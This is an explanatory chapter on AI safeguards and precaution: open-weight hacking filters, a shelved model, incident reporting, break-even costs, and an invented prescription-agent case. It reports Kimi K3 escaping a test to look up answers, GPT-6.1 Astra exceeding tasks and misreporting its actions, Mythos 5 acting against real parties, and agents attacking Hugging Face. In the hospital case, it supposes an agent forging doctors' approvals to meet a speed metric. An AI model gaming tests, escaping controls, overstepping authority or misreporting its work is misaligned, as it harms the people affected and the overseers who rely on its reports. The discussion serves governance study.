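Vetting users also does little to protect against misalignment. The UK AI Security Institute was about as trustworthy as a user can be, but Mythos 5 still acted against real people and organisations during the institute's tests.

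### A model with less training in hacking

The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced its Kimi K3.1 Pro model on 23 October and promised to publish the weights by 4 November. It could not rely on vetting or monitoring once people had downloaded the model, so it tried to make the model itself less dangerous by removing material about cyberattacks from its training.

Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

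| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, trained with the cyberattack material | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

Moonshot's further training would have raised the score by 57.2 percentage points, but removing the material cut that gain by 9.5 points, about a sixth. Most of the remaining skill probably comes from programming ability, which Moonshot wanted to keep.

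The result is useful because, as Maier (2026) points out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, developers rarely publish a comparison of the same model with and without a safeguard. Removing the material had a real but modest effect. By Moonshot's count, the version with the material left in would have been the best freely available hacking model, while the released model scored below DeepSeek's.

Outsiders cannot check the scores because the test is Moonshot's own. The scores also don't measure how hard it would be for someone with the weights to train the missing skill back in. Removing the material deals mainly with malicious users. In August, the earlier Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment to look up the answers online. A model with weaker hacking skills might find such an escape harder, but removing the material does not remove the tendency to cheat.

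### A model that stayed on the shelf

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model had done worse than its predecessor on tests of whether it stayed within its authorised task and whether it reported what it had done, according to *More Deceptive Than Predecessor* (Kanchwala, 2026). Vetting customers would not have solved this, because the model could exceed its instructions even when the customer was honest.

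The decision shows that a large AI company will give up a planned product because of alignment test results, before it hurts anyone. It does not show how much harm the model would have done, or that the tests would catch a model that behaves better when it recognises a test.

Cancelling a release also protects only the people the release would have affected. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an internal research model that no customer could use. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that development had to be safe "no matter whether that's in the company, or when we ship it" (quoted in Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

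Jain also described a trade-off in which a model that stops to ask permission at every obstacle stays within its task but gets little done. Kobie (2026), in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, quotes her on the need to also avoid "laziness". The delay was short, since OpenAI published the successor's safety report, *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), on 17 November.

### Harms that people can learn from

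For harms at the lower levels of severity, it is often reasonable to release a system with ordinary precautions and fix problems as they appear. Users report what went wrong, the company repairs the damage and pays for it, and other companies learn to avoid the same fault. For example, after an agent deletes one company's database, thousands of other companies may move their backups to where agents can't reach them.

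Incident reporting works badly when one system serves too many purposes. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, examined nine industries, including aviation, nuclear power and medicine. They found that systems rarely combine learning from incidents with holding companies responsible for them, because the two goals require different designs. An engineer will describe her own mistake in detail if the report is confidential, but not if it goes to an official who can fine her employer. Wei and Heim suggest a voluntary system for learning and a separate one through which the public can bring cases to a regulator.

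AI could also need several reporting channels, since the developer and the victim often each hold only part of the evidence. American aviation has at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups, such as pilots, flight attendants and technicians. Public AI incident databases are a weaker substitute because they often lack the details engineers need to prevent a repeat.

Liability gives companies a reason to be careful, as long as they can pay for the damage they cause. A company worth $1 billion that causes $100 billion of damage can cover at most 1% of it, so the threat of a lawsuit does much less to prevent the largest harms. Plaintiffs also have to prove what caused the harm, which is one more reason to keep good logs.

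Even low-severity harms can include deaths, which no repair or payment can reverse. Society survives such cases and can learn from them, but the lessons come too late for the people who died. A company that already knows about a fatal fault has no excuse for waiting to learn more.

### Harms to prevent before the first case

Gomez and colleagues give three conditions that together justify raising the alarm before any harm has occurred:

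- there is little time to intervene
- severe and irreversible harm is likely if nobody acts
- no single party can see both the danger and the harm it leads to

A developer who discovers that a model has helped someone with a biological weapon can see the conversation but not the laboratory, and by the time a hospital sees the first patients it may be too late. The developer should therefore act on a single case. Health authorities have a similar rule for some diseases. A country must report even one case of smallpox to the World Health Organization immediately.

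Gomez and colleagues also break irreversibility into four questions: whether people can contain the event, regain control of the system, restore the technology to its earlier state, and do the same for society. The answers may differ. For example, after someone steals a model's weights, the developer still controls its own copy, but nobody can contain the stolen one.

Some company policies already require earlier safeguards for more dangerous models. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* required safeguards before release for a model with "High" capability, but during development for one with "Critical" capability. This makes sense because a model that can do enormous damage is dangerous even before its release. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model the company had rated Critical, because it could attack well-protected computers without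 human guidance. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, some developers have also promised to stop developing a model if a dangerous ability appears before they have safeguards for it.

### Is precaution without evidence arbitrary?

Precautions cost money and block useful work. OpenAI's new monitoring requires about 20% extra computing, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Filters that stop a would-be poisoner can also stop a researcher looking for an antidote.

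Critics add that without evidence, the choice of what to fear is arbitrary, because people can imagine disasters that result from too much caution as well as too little. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued more generally that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option, including precaution, because each carries some risk.

One reply is that an assessor does not need an exact probability, only a view on whether it is above the point at which a safeguard pays for itself:

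break-even probability = yearly cost of the safeguard ÷ (loss × share of the risk it removes)

If a safeguard costs $50 million a year and would halve the risk of a $100 billion disaster, then:

$50 million ÷ ($100 billion × 0.5) = 1 in 1,000

The safeguard is worth buying if the chance of the disaster is more than 1 in 1,000 a year. The Delphi experts thought the chance was far higher. They also expected cost-effective measures to remove nearly half the danger from weapons and cyberattacks.

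This calculation does not fully answer the critics, because a large enough imagined loss can justify almost any expense, however far-fetched the scenario. Shah and colleagues limit the problem by preparing only for dangers where they can foresee how AI would gain the necessary abilities, and leaving more speculative ones to later research. A developer can also choose its thresholds in advance and say what evidence would change them, so that safeguards depend on test results rather than on how frightening a scenario sounds. However, a company that sets its own thresholds still has a motive to set them high.

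People can also often relax a precaution later. In 1974, biologists who had learned to combine DNA from different species asked their colleagues to postpone some experiments, although no accident had happened. The US government issued strict laboratory rules in 1976 and loosened them within a few years, as the work proved safer than many had feared.

Anthropic did something similar much faster. It deliberately made the first Fable model's safeguards cautious enough to catch some harmless requests, and they affected less than 5% of sessions on average, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that two months later the company cut the biology blocks by about 85% while still barring work such as virology. Moonshot cannot correct safeguards that turn out to be too weak, because it cannot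 take back weights that people have downloaded.

Precautions can also do permanent harm, such as when a patient dies waiting for a delayed medicine. The case for taking precautions against an unprecedented harm is therefore strongest when the harm would be very large and irreversible, it is clear how it could happen, and the precautions can be undone later.

### Choosing safeguards for a prescription agent

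In this invented example, a group of hospitals uses an AI agent to approve repeat prescriptions. The agent reads patients' messages and records, then sends its approvals to a pharmacy. On a normal night, it approves about 30 refills of opioid painkillers. One morning, a pharmacist finds that it approved 400 overnight. She cancels 388, but 12 patients have already collected their pills. One takes too many and spends two nights in hospital. The actual harm is level 2, but the potential harm is at least level 3 because an opioid overdose can kill.

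The hospitals' security manager suspects fraud because criminals can sell opioids, the requests arrived at night, and the agent acts on messages from strangers. He shuts the agent down for a day, makes every patient prove their identity, and switches it back on.

That night the agent approves another 400 refills. All the requests come from real patients, who pass the identity check. Their doctors had stopped the prescriptions months earlier, but a software update on Tuesday removed the stop dates from the agent's copy of the records. The new check has prevented none of the bad refills and has delayed medicine for patients with epilepsy who could not find their documents.

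The manager could have tested his theory before acting on it. Fraud would probably have left traces such as new accounts or shared delivery addresses. He could also have given a copy of the agent the same requests with the stop dates restored. If the copy had refused nearly all of them, the missing dates would have been the likely cause.

A third possible explanation is that the hospitals judged the agent by how quickly it cleared the queue, so it entered the approvals for stopped prescriptions itself, knowing that they had to come from a doctor. The table shows how well four safeguards would have worked in each case.

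| Safeguard | Stop dates missing | Criminals posing as patients | Agent entering doctors' approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | No help | Stops most of them | No help |
| Automatic comparison with the original records | Stops nearly all | Helps only if the doctor had stopped the drug | Helps only if the agent cannot change the records |
| No permission to enter approvals | No help | No help | Stops it |
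| Pharmacist reviews each opioid refill | Stops most, if she sees the original record | Stops some | Stops most, if she checks with the doctor |

The pharmacist's review should come first, because it helps in all three cases and nobody can undo an overdose. Thirty refills a night are few enough for her to read each one properly. The hospitals should then add the automatic comparison, which deals with the cause, and remove the agent's permission to enter approvals, which takes almost no work. They can leave out the identity checks unless they find signs of fraud. Refills of other medicines can go ahead without the pharmacist once the comparison has worked at one clinic for a few weeks.

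If the copy of the agent had approved the same refills when given the stop dates, repairing the records would not have been enough. The hospitals should then have kept the agent switched off until its developer could explain why it had approved them.
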